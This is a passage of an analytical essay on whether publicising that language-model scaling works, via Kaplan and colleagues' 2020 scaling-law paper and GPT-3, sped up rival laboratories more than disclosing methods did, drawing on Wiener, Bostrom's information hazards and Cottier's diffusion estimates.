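# Publishing that scaling works versus publishing how to scale

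## Showing that a method works and showing how to carry it out

Researchers who publish work on artificial intelligence may disclose that a method works, or they may disclose how to carry it out, including the settings, code, data handling and engineering that someone else would need to reproduce it. Most publications do some of each. This distinction is central to a dispute about the years 2020 to 2022, when a few researchers and essayists publicized the finding that language models (programs that predict how a text continues) improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more text with more computation. On one account, this finding alone led rival laboratories and their funders to spend heavily, and so sped up AI more than any technical detail could have. On another account, anyone could have discovered that scaling worked, and it was mainly the published methods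 that helped competitors catch up.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Developers train the model on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens. The network makes a prediction for each token, and the training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

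The formula C ≈ 6ND connects the three quantities. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper from OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and that working out the corrections takes about twice as many, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 2,600 times as much.

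Loss is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long stretch of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it a probability of one in two would have a loss of about 0.7.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute used. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws. In their fits, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 if data and compute are not in short supply. The exponent for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute.

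Small changes in loss can matter a good deal, however. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun after the release of GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern compares a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" with one that always picks the right pronoun. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A formula for the loss therefore doesn't predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, and claiming that the loss will keep falling is different from claiming that a larger model will be able to do something worth paying for. The scaling hypothesis goes further than both claims. It holds that much more capable AI will come mainly from enlarging known kinds of network, data and compute. In the strong version that Gwern describes, increasingly sophisticated behaviour emerges by itself once someone has found an architecture that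 scales.

### The secret that Wiener thought worth keeping

The idea that a result alone can be more useful to a rival than the method behind it is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener applied it to nuclear weapons in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He called the possibility of building one "the one secret concerning the atomic bomb which might have been kept", and wrote that the United States had given it to everybody without hesitation. He compared science to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about a message is that it is not gibberish, since otherwise the whole effort may be wasted. Scientists studying nature are in the same position, and Wiener thought that one who knows a problem has an answer is already some fifty per cent of the way to it. People who repeat this remark tend to leave out his further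 premise that able scientists and adequate laboratories were by then so widely distributed that others would work out the rest in a few years.

The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and Wiener offered no measurement for it, but the mechanism is plausible enough. Gwern applied it to AI, quoting the passage at length next to a remark about the earlier revival of neural networks by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading researchers. Sutskever said that the ideas already existed, and that once there was enough data and compute, the missing piece was "conviction" that the combination would work. If conviction is what rivals lack, a convincing demonstration supplies it, even if the demonstrators release no code.

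The comparison with the bomb is weak because a single test shows every onlooker whether a bomb works, while scaling is a matter of degree. Researchers already knew in 2020 that a larger network trained on more text would do somewhat better. They didn't know how much better, for how many more doublings in scale, or whether the gain would be worth the price. A published curve only partly answers these questions, so two competent readers could look at the same curve and disagree about whether to spend the money.

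Wiener had in mind governments that would pay almost anything for a bomb, but the readers of a machine-learning paper include academics and small firms that may be convinced by a result and still lack the money to act on it. Ben Cottier's *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* introduces a series of case studies, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, of how models similar to GPT-3 spread to other developers. The series summary, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, puts the compute cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million (90 per cent confidence interval: $5 million to $33 million) and the total with trials and preliminary experiments at $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). These are one analyst's estimates, with wide intervals, but even the low end is more than most people who could download the paper could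 afford. Cottier found that limited access to compute held back the development of such models more than anything else, including a lack of expertise.

### Idea, data and attention hazards

People usually discuss such cases in terms from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of his forms fit the publication of AI research rather well.

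An idea hazard arises when a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the details. Bostrom includes demonstrations that something is possible, and his example, like Wiener's, is the nuclear bomb. Announcing that a very large language model can do arithmetic or translate from a few examples, without saying how it was built, is an idea hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint. The counterpart in AI is the training recipe, along with the code and the finished model if the developer releases them. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. Essays and interviews about scaling fall into this category. They usually contained no new experiments, but a busy executive or investor could still learn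 from them which of the many published papers to take seriously.

Bostrom also warns that clumsily suppressing an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. A laboratory that announces a striking result but conspicuously withholds the method may therefore signal to adversaries that the method is valuable.

Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious each one is, so his typology does not show whether idea hazards outweigh data hazards. Many of his examples also involve an enemy, whereas Google and DeepMind read OpenAI's papers as competitors, and the harm, if it is one, is that everybody moves faster and with less care. One can ask how much a publication accelerated AI without settling whether a faster pace is harmful on balance.

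### Sorting a paper claim by claim

Researchers can disclose more or less of how to carry out a method. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes the usual pattern. The paper states the innovation, gives some reason why it works and reports results, while the code serves as the equivalent of a biologist's lab notebook. The trained model is its own best description, and others can use it immediately, unlike the description of an optical experiment. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the options as basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, likewise treats openness about capabilities as separate from openness about science, source code or data.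 Full disclosure was never the norm, and Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed out that researchers often leave out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication.

A single paper can show both that scaling works and how to do it, so whole papers should not be labeled as one or the other. OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" shows that scaling works by reporting that loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude, with no sign of flattening at the upper end. It also shows how to scale, with a formula for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data, another for the best batch size (how much text to process before each adjustment of the parameters), and a description of the training schedule. Other claims are harder to classify, such as the finding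 that the network's depth relative to its width hardly matters within wide limits. This reads like a general truth about scaling, but its practical use is to save engineers a round of expensive experiments.

A workable test is to ask what a laboratory would do differently after reading a claim. Claims that affect whether it starts a large project show that the method works, and claims that affect what its engineers do once the project has begun show how to carry it out. The test is imperfect because a recipe that halves the cost may also persuade a laboratory to start a project it would not have funded at full price.

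One can assess what a given publication did by asking what it disclosed, what was already public, who changed their plans because of it, and what resources were needed to act on the information.

The second is easy to neglect because a famous paper tends to get the credit for earlier work. The Chinese company Baidu, for instance, released what Gwern calls an "early scaling paper" in 2017, three years before OpenAI's.

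It is usually hardest to establish whether a publication changed anyone's plans. A rival's large model that appears after GPT-3 is weak evidence, because the rival may have been planning it already. A budget, hiring plan or participant's account that shows the rival's plans before and after publication would be better evidence. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the actors who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Their framework covers deliberate misuse rather than competition between laboratories, but the point applies there too. A bare result adds belief, so it should matter most to an organisation that has the money and engineers but doubts that scaling works, while a recipe should matter most to one that is already persuaded but lacks the skill.

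The cost of replication can fall over time. Rethink Priorities estimated that the final training run of OPT-175B, Meta's May 2022 copy of GPT-3, cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of the figure for the original. Better chips account for part of the fall. Cottier also thought that published insights and open-source software had made replication technically easier. The cost of acting on a result published without its method therefore depends partly on how many methods other people have since published, so the two kinds of disclosure are not fully independent.

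### Counterfactual acceleration

A publication speeds up AI if it makes something happen earlier than it would have otherwise, and the difference between the two dates is called the counterfactual acceleration. Suppose that a laboratory publishes a result in May, and that a rival reads it, changes its plans and finishes a similar model twelve months later. Suppose also that a third group would have published the same result in November. Without the May paper, the rival would have started six months later and, other things being equal, finished six months later. The acceleration is therefore six months, even though the rival built its model in response to the May paper. If the third group had been ready to publish in June, the acceleration would have been one month.

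Simultaneous discovery therefore matters a great deal to the argument. Cottier calls it multiple discovery and defines it as two actors independently arriving at the same idea or result, probably in part by drawing on the same earlier work. He guessed that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, it would have taken about six months for someone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90 per cent interval was one to eighteen months, which ranges from almost no lead to a very substantial one.

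Even when rediscovery is nearly certain, it can take time. Wiener recalled that during the Second World War the same type of integral equation came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Because secrecy kept the groups apart, each had to solve it afresh. He estimated that this caused a delay of six months to a year, and probably more.

The six-month estimate refers to the time until the next discovery, which would help other laboratories only once it was disclosed. If the second group had kept its finding to itself, the remaining laboratories would have had to wait for a third discovery, and the original publication would have brought their work forward by more than six months. How much simultaneous discovery reduces the effect of publication therefore depends on whether the second group discloses its finding, as well as on when it makes the discovery.

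Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore how likely another group is to publish the same thing soon, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" There is a good case for this rule, because without it each group can justify publishing by saying that another group would do so anyway. But a historian of the GPT-3 period cannot ignore that likelihood, because a large part of the historian's task is to find out whether another group was about to publish.

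## The first language-model scaling laws: Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020

OpenAI released "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" in January 2020, four months before it announced GPT-3. Other researchers had already published parts of the paper's case for scale and of its practical advice, so it is hard to say how much the paper itself changed.

### What the researchers trained and measured

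Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and trained them on 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, about 23 billion tokens. They varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the amount of text from 22 million tokens to the full collection. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the table that converts each token into numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them. They also varied the models' depth and width, the length of the passage a model could take into account, and the batch size.

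A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times and processed about half a million tokens before each update. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, such a run needed about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for the largest model, less than half a per cent of what GPT-3 required. Any large laboratory could probably have done a study of this kind, even with all the smaller runs included.

The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not in short supply:

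L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The formula for N applies to models trained on ample text until they stop improving, and the formula for D applies to large models trained on limited text. The formula for C assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and training. It measures C in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

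The predicted loss is about 2.66 for a compute budget of one petaflop/s-day. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, which lowers it to 2.37, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.11. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from about 7 per cent to 9 per cent and then to 12 per cent. Ten times the parameters would multiply the loss by 0.84, and ten times the data by 0.80, again with the other resources in ample supply. For all three resources, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by a little less than the one before.

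### How to spend a larger budget

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train for longer, or do some of each. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into size, with parameters (N) growing as about C^0.73 and training tokens (D) as about C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the model should have about 5.4 times the parameters and train on about 1.9 times the tokens. With a thousand times the compute, it should have about 155 times the parameters and train on about 6.5 times the tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper revised this split in 2022.

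The advice looks odd next to the separate laws for parameters and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that data has the larger exponent, so the same relative increase in data seems to reduce the loss faster. But the law for data describes a model that has run out of fresh text. A developer who is short of compute usually has text to spare, and has to choose between a larger model and more training steps. For this choice the OpenAI researchers fitted another formula, in which S is the number of times the training procedure adjusts the parameters, assuming large batches:

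L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2.1 × 10³ / S)^0.76

The term with N is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely. The term with S is the excess that remains because training stops. Its exponent is about ten times as large, so the excess shrinks quickly at first, and further steps soon reduce it too little to justify the compute they use. To find the best combination of N and S, the researchers held the compute fixed and set the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero. At that point 0.077 times the N term equals 0.76 times the S term, so the S term is about a tenth of the N term. The developer should therefore train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10 per cent above its final level.

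The extra text goes almost entirely into larger batches. The best batch size grows as about C^0.24, while the number of steps grows only as C^0.03, which the researchers thought might be consistent with no growth. Many chips can process a large batch in parallel, but each step has to wait for the previous one, so a developer with more chips could train a much larger model without many more sequential steps.

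The researchers also estimated the benefit of their advice over the more usual habit of training until the loss is within about 2 per cent of its final level. They calculated from their fitted formula, without directly comparing two large training runs, that the recommended method reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65 per cent less compute. By the same formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, so a competent team that guessed the size might not have lost very much.

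### The case for scale and the advice to engineers

Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss fell smoothly with scale over about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size. Loss on books and Wikipedia articles fell in parallel with loss on web pages, so the improvement didn't depend on the particular text. The researchers concluded that larger models would continue to perform better and that "Big models may be more important than big data."

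Early stopping, allocation and batch size all belong with the practical advice. Batches above a critical size waste compute, and the researchers found that this size depends on the loss and not directly on the size of the model. It roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13 per cent, and was between one and two million tokens for the largest models they could train. They also gave a rule of thumb for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, and reported that the exact schedule for lowering it mattered little.

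Engineers could also choose a model's shape to suit their hardware, since a model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of the 48-layer design used for GPT-2. The researchers noted that wide networks are easier to spread across many chips, but they left how to do this to further work. A laboratory that wanted to train a model a hundred times larger would still have had to solve that problem itself or use someone else's solution.

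The formulas for predicting loss support the case for scale because they forecast the return on a large investment. They are also practical advice, since a laboratory can check the forecast by training a few small models of its own and extrapolating. OpenAI later used this kind of forecast for GPT-4, a much larger project. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its staff predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, by fitting a curve to models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. Unlike the 2020 formulas, that curve included a constant for the loss that no amount of scale removes.

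Kaplan and colleagues also warned that their scaling laws must eventually break down. Natural language is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and the laws themselves would eventually contradict each other. If a developer follows the paper's advice on allocating compute, the amount of training text grows slowly. Once the amount of text limits performance, the law for data allows the loss to fall only as about C^-0.03, where C is compute, while the law for compute predicts C^-0.05. The two predictions meet at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, and the laws must break down at or before that point. The researchers described it as still many orders of magnitude away, but they also said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within that range, so a careful reader in January 2020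 had reason to doubt that the trend would hold for a model of its size.

The researchers also acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, so they had no good way to tell when to trust them. They left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and suspected that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in ability.

### What others had already published

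By January 2020, the idea that error falls predictably as data grows was at least two years old. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues reported experiments at Baidu on machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model for each portion, and plotted the error against the amount of data. The project took about 50 years of GPU time. Error followed a power law in all four fields, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, which means that ten times the data would reduce the error by about 15% to 55%.

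Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If that is right, a new design gives a one-time gain while more data keeps improving results, which is already close to the case for scaling. They presented scale as a lower-risk complement to the search for new architectures, and suggested that companies use the curves to estimate how much data and compute an improvement would require. They cited precedents, including work from 2001 in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained language programs on subsets of a billion-word collection.

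Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) came closer still to the OpenAI result. Their paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined model size and data in a single formula four months before OpenAI's paper appeared. In its simplest form, the formula gives the error as the sum of a term that shrinks with data, a term that shrinks with model size, and a constant that neither more data nor a larger model can reduce. They tested it on six image datasets and three collections of text. On the largest text collection, they fitted the formula to small models trained on little data and used it to predict the error of larger configurations, with an average deviation of 0.5 per cent.

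Rosenfeld and colleagues also worked out how to find the combination of model size and data that reaches a given error with the least training compute. They assumed that compute is proportional to the product of the two, minimised that product, and derived the best ratio. This is the same kind of problem as OpenAI's question about a fixed compute budget, and they published it in September 2019. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, about a thirty-seventh of OpenAI's largest, and their largest text collection had 100 million words against OpenAI's 16 billion. They presented the ratio as one use of their formula and did not turn it into a recommendation for large language models.

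Two years earlier, OpenAI's own *AI and compute* (2018) had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier wording that gave 3.5 months, and notes that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. OpenAI's post showed competitors that leading developers were prepared to pay for much larger experiments. It described compute as a key component of progress, but its headline trend measured only how much compute developers used, and it gave no formula for how much a model would improve with more.

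Kaplan and colleagues combined these lines of work. They measured performance against compute, which is what a laboratory pays for, in Transformer language models far larger than those in the earlier studies. They also gave numerical advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that the best model size grew more slowly than the data, but the OpenAI researchers concluded that data could grow more slowly than the model. The two groups had asked somewhat different questions, since the Baidu researchers looked for the best model size for a given amount of data, without holding compute fixed. Still, a laboratory that had read only the Baidu paper would have been more inclined to collect text than to build an enormous model.

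Some of the practical advice also had precedents. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had published the theory of critical batch size in 2018. In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge parallels with Aran Komatsuzaki's *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) on how to allocate compute.

### The delay before publication

OpenAI had its results at least about four months before it published them. Kaplan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared after they had completed their own work, so they had finished by September 2019. However, four months is not a long time to write up and check a technical paper, and it is unclear from the footnote whether anyone delayed publication on purpose.

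OpenAI was becoming more secretive. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published a long article about the company in *MIT Technology Review*. She had spent three days at its office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), published that week. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of her article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI had kept some recent projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press. A forum discussion, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, quotes her description of the company as "obsessed with maintaining secrecy", which she based on nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees and others in the field. Several participants in the discussion thought her tone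 was harsher than her findings justified.

Some people remember the article as saying, more specifically, that OpenAI hid its scaling results for about six months as a competitive advantage and that others published similar work soon afterwards. Neither the summary nor the paragraph reproduced in the forum discussion mentions scaling results or a period of six months, so they can't confirm this claim. It is compatible with the footnote, which gives a minimum of about four months. If accurate, the claim is some evidence that the people who knew the result best thought it would help rivals. It would also suggest that secrecy gained OpenAI little time, since Rosenfeld's group had reached a similar formula independently.

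### Whether the paper brought anything forward

There is a strong case that publishing the paper sped up the field only slightly. The basic regularity had been public since 2017, and a formula combining model size and data had been public since September 2019. Any laboratory that doubted whether these results applied to large language models could have tested them on its own small models at modest cost. If OpenAI had not published the paper, rivals would have lacked its confirmation at 1.5 billion parameters and its figures for allocating compute, but they could have obtained both by repeating the study.

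One could object that few people believed the result until a well-funded laboratory acted on it. The Baidu paper had been available for more than two years when OpenAI announced GPT-3, yet GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier network. Gwern, who had read the scaling papers and was more receptive to them than most, admitted that he had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, based on other large language models of the time, including Google's T5, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He called the scaling hypothesis "so unpopular an idea" that few organisations were likely to change their research approach even after GPT-3.

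This reply weakens the argument from simultaneous discovery. If hardly anyone believes a result, it matters little that three groups have published it, and the third paper could still be the one that persuades people. But there is little sign that OpenAI's paper did so. Even Gwern still expected diminishing returns after reading it, and he changed his mind only when he saw GPT-3.

Gwern is only one observer, though, and he was describing the public reaction. Executives at Google or DeepMind could have drawn conclusions from the paper without telling anyone. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were also building larger language models, so at least some well-funded developers already believed that size helped. They may not have been convinced that models ten or a hundred times larger still were worth the money, and the paper's largest model was too small to settle that.

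OpenAI was the clearest beneficiary of the research. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the advice to favour model size as "leading to the development of large models such as GPT-3". That may well be true, but OpenAI could have built GPT-3 on the same schedule without publishing the scaling laws. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, also co-wrote the scaling paper, and he and his colleagues had the results months before outsiders did.

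The paper therefore probably did little to speed up outsiders' work before May 2020. Its practical advice could matter more afterwards, because a developer persuaded by GPT-3 could get a model size and a batch size from the published formulas instead of training a series of smaller models to work them out.

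## GPT-3 and the laboratories that followed it, 2020 to 2022

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI released *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in which Tom Brown and 30 colleagues introduced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, and they had trained it with more than a hundred times the compute of GPT-2. GPT-3 gave rivals evidence on two questions that Kaplan and colleagues had left open: whether a lower loss would make a model better at useful tasks, and whether a much bigger model would be worth its price.

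### What the paper showed and what OpenAI kept back

Developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on examples of that task, which changes its parameters. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt, the text the model continues. For example, a user writes an instruction to translate English into French, then an English phrase with its French equivalent, then a new English word. The model has only learned to predict text, but the most likely continuation of this prompt is the new word's French translation. The same model could attempt trivia questions, grammar correction or arithmetic without a new dataset or training run for each.

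GPT-3's results were uneven. According to Shevlane, it beat specially trained models on some sets of trivia questions, and it correctly answered 83 per cent of a set of common-sense questions about the physical world, more than any earlier model. Its scores on reading comprehension ranged from 36 to 85 per cent, mostly below those of specialised models, and it translated into English better than out of it. For a laboratory weighing a large investment, these weaknesses probably mattered less than the fact that one generic method had produced all of the abilities. The developers had not built in any special procedure for parsing sentences or answering quiz questions, so a rival with enough chips had no obvious trick to discover before trying to build a similar model.

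OpenAI did not release the trained model. Outsiders could only send text to a copy on the company's computers and receive its response, through an application programming interface (API). *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that this arrangement let OpenAI set rules for how people used GPT-3, which a developer can't do once others have downloaded a model. OpenAI also neither released nor explained the software it used to spread training over many chips. The GPT-3 paper therefore mostly demonstrated that scaling worked, but it did give the architecture and the main training settings. The volunteer research group EleutherAI later reused those settings instead of searching for its own.

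OpenAI also delayed the GPT-3 paper. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, guessed that GPT-3 had finished training in October 2019, seven months before publication, and that OpenAI could have published about four months sooner than it did. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron confirmed the delay and said it was partly due to concern about speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Cameron didn't think a few months mattered much, and recalled that the wait was tense because another laboratory might have published first. So at least some people at OpenAI took the possibility of simultaneous discovery seriously, although it is unclear whether they had good reason to.

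### The attention that came in July

OpenAI's staff also tried to keep the paper from attracting attention. They wrote what Cameron called "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and discussion of the model's weaknesses, and put little emphasis on samples of its writing. Unlike with GPT-2, the company published no accompanying blog post.

In June, however, OpenAI opened the API to early customers as a trial product, and a product needs publicity. Shevlane found that worldwide Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at one or two per cent of their peak until 11 July and reached it in the week of 19 to 25 July, about eight weeks after the paper. He also collected some 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July, which rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The tweets that drew the most engagement showed GPT-3 writing working software. "GPT-3" made up a larger share of Google searches in China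 than in any other country, but few people there use Google, so this is weak evidence of Chinese interest in general.

A language-model researcher at Google or DeepMind could have understood the paper on the day it came out. Executives and investors were more likely to notice a program that wrote code on request, which was hard to miss by July. OpenAI's technical result and the popular demonstration came about seven weeks apart. Later models took many months to plan, train and publish, so their dates can't show which of the two prompted them.

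### Who followed, and how soon

The Rethink Priorities series is the most detailed study of what other developers did after GPT-3. Cottier studied nine models closely, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, from the international collaboration BigScience. Seven of the nine met his definition of a GPT-3-like model. The other two, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-α, were clearly less capable, but he included them as attempts that fell short.

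Cottier found candidates by filtering a public database for language models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute, and by asking other researchers about models he might have missed. He spent roughly 500 hours on the project in 2022 and consulted around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. In the notes to his own database, he warns that it is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable available. According to the Rethink Priorities summary, many of the main conclusions rest on argument and intuition rather than hard evidence, and they come from a few cases in one narrow field.

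DeepMind trained the first model better than GPT-3, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, for 920 hours in November and December 2020. Gopher therefore existed seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind didn't publish the Gopher paper until December 2021, about nineteen months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimated that it could have appeared nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind withheld the model to limit the spread of things that could cause harm "if not aligned further". Cottier speculated that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

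Cottier identified nine models of GPT-3's scale between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, Google built LaMDA-PT and PaLM, and Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG. The others were HyperCLOVA from Naver in South Korea, Jurassic-1-Jumbo from AI21 Labs in Israel, and the Chinese models Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Each group changed something from GPT-3, such as the size, the language or the way of splitting text into tokens, probably because a new result earns more recognition than a repetition. None of the groups made its model's weights widely available.

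Rethink Priorities counted 23 months from GPT-3 to the first model that equalled it and that outsiders could download. That model was OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3. Its accuracy averaged about 2 per cent lower on the 14 benchmarks used for both models, and Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. By contrast, other groups had released open replicas of GPT-2 within four to seven months of its announcement. Shevlane attributes the difference to scale, since copying GPT-3 required far more computing hardware and an engineering team that could use it efficiently.

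EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, but it couldn't get enough chips and ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, put the chance that the group had the necessary talent at 40 to 50 per cent. Cottier considered this overconfident, but thought the group would have had a better than 20 per cent chance of matching GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough compute from the start. Few groups had the means to follow GPT-3's example. Rethink Priorities was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from 2020 to 2022 came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or from a collaboration that included one.

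Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that made such projects easier or more likely, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. He thought Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and that the benefits of scaling were predictable. In his view, nothing else OpenAI published about GPT-3 had much effect on them. If he is right, the bare result mattered most to the two rivals best able to compete with OpenAI.

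### How Cottier arrived at eleven months

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just before its release, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
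| Upper range of the same trend | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |

For the average trend, he took a chart of the compute used to train well-known AI systems, left out GPT-3, and extended the trend lines with a straight edge until they reached GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Depending on which systems and years he included, the lines reached that level 9, 17, 22, 33 or 75 months after GPT-3's release. He weighted these five figures by how much he trusted them and got an average of about 25 months.

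The 75-month result comes from a short and noisy series. He left it out when he calculated the spread of the results but kept it in the average. If it is removed and the other four weights are scaled up, the average drops to about 19 months and the final estimate drops from 11 months to about 9. He also recognised a more basic problem, that an average trend predicts when a typical prominent system will reach a given level of compute, while GPT-3 was the most expensive system of its day. For that reason he gave the trend-based average a weight of only 30 per cent in the final estimate, but it still accounts for more than two thirds of the 11 months.

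He tried to correct for this in his second estimate. Language models trained with about ten times the compute of the trend line had been common, so he asked when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. It would do so in late July 2020, two months after the paper. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to the quantity he wanted, and gave it half the weight. One of his examples is Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, which took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a third of GPT-3's compute. Google had already paid for a training run of roughly that order of magnitude four months before GPT-3 appeared. But he judged by eye what counted as a common deviation, and a somewhat smaller allowance would have made GPT-3 look considerably earlier.

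The third estimate depends on a single remark by an unnamed researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier" than they would otherwise have gone, but said it was hard to know for sure. Other groups had been training larger and better models every few months, but it wasn't clear to everyone that scale was the main reason for the improvement. Cottier noted that the remark is about GPT-3's influence and only indirectly about when people expected such a model.

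The interval is narrower than the evidence allows. Each of the three estimates has a margin of ten months either way, which is one standard deviation of the four remaining trend results. If errors follow a normal distribution, one standard deviation either side covers about two thirds of cases, not 90 per cent. Averaging then shrinks the margin to six months, but only if the three errors are independent, and the first two estimates use the same data. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same inputs would give an interval of 1 to 21 months. Cottier said that the interval should probably be wider because of this correlation. His inputs range from GPT-3 being two months ahead of its time to two years ahead, and the average of 11 months hides that spread.

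### From eleven months to six

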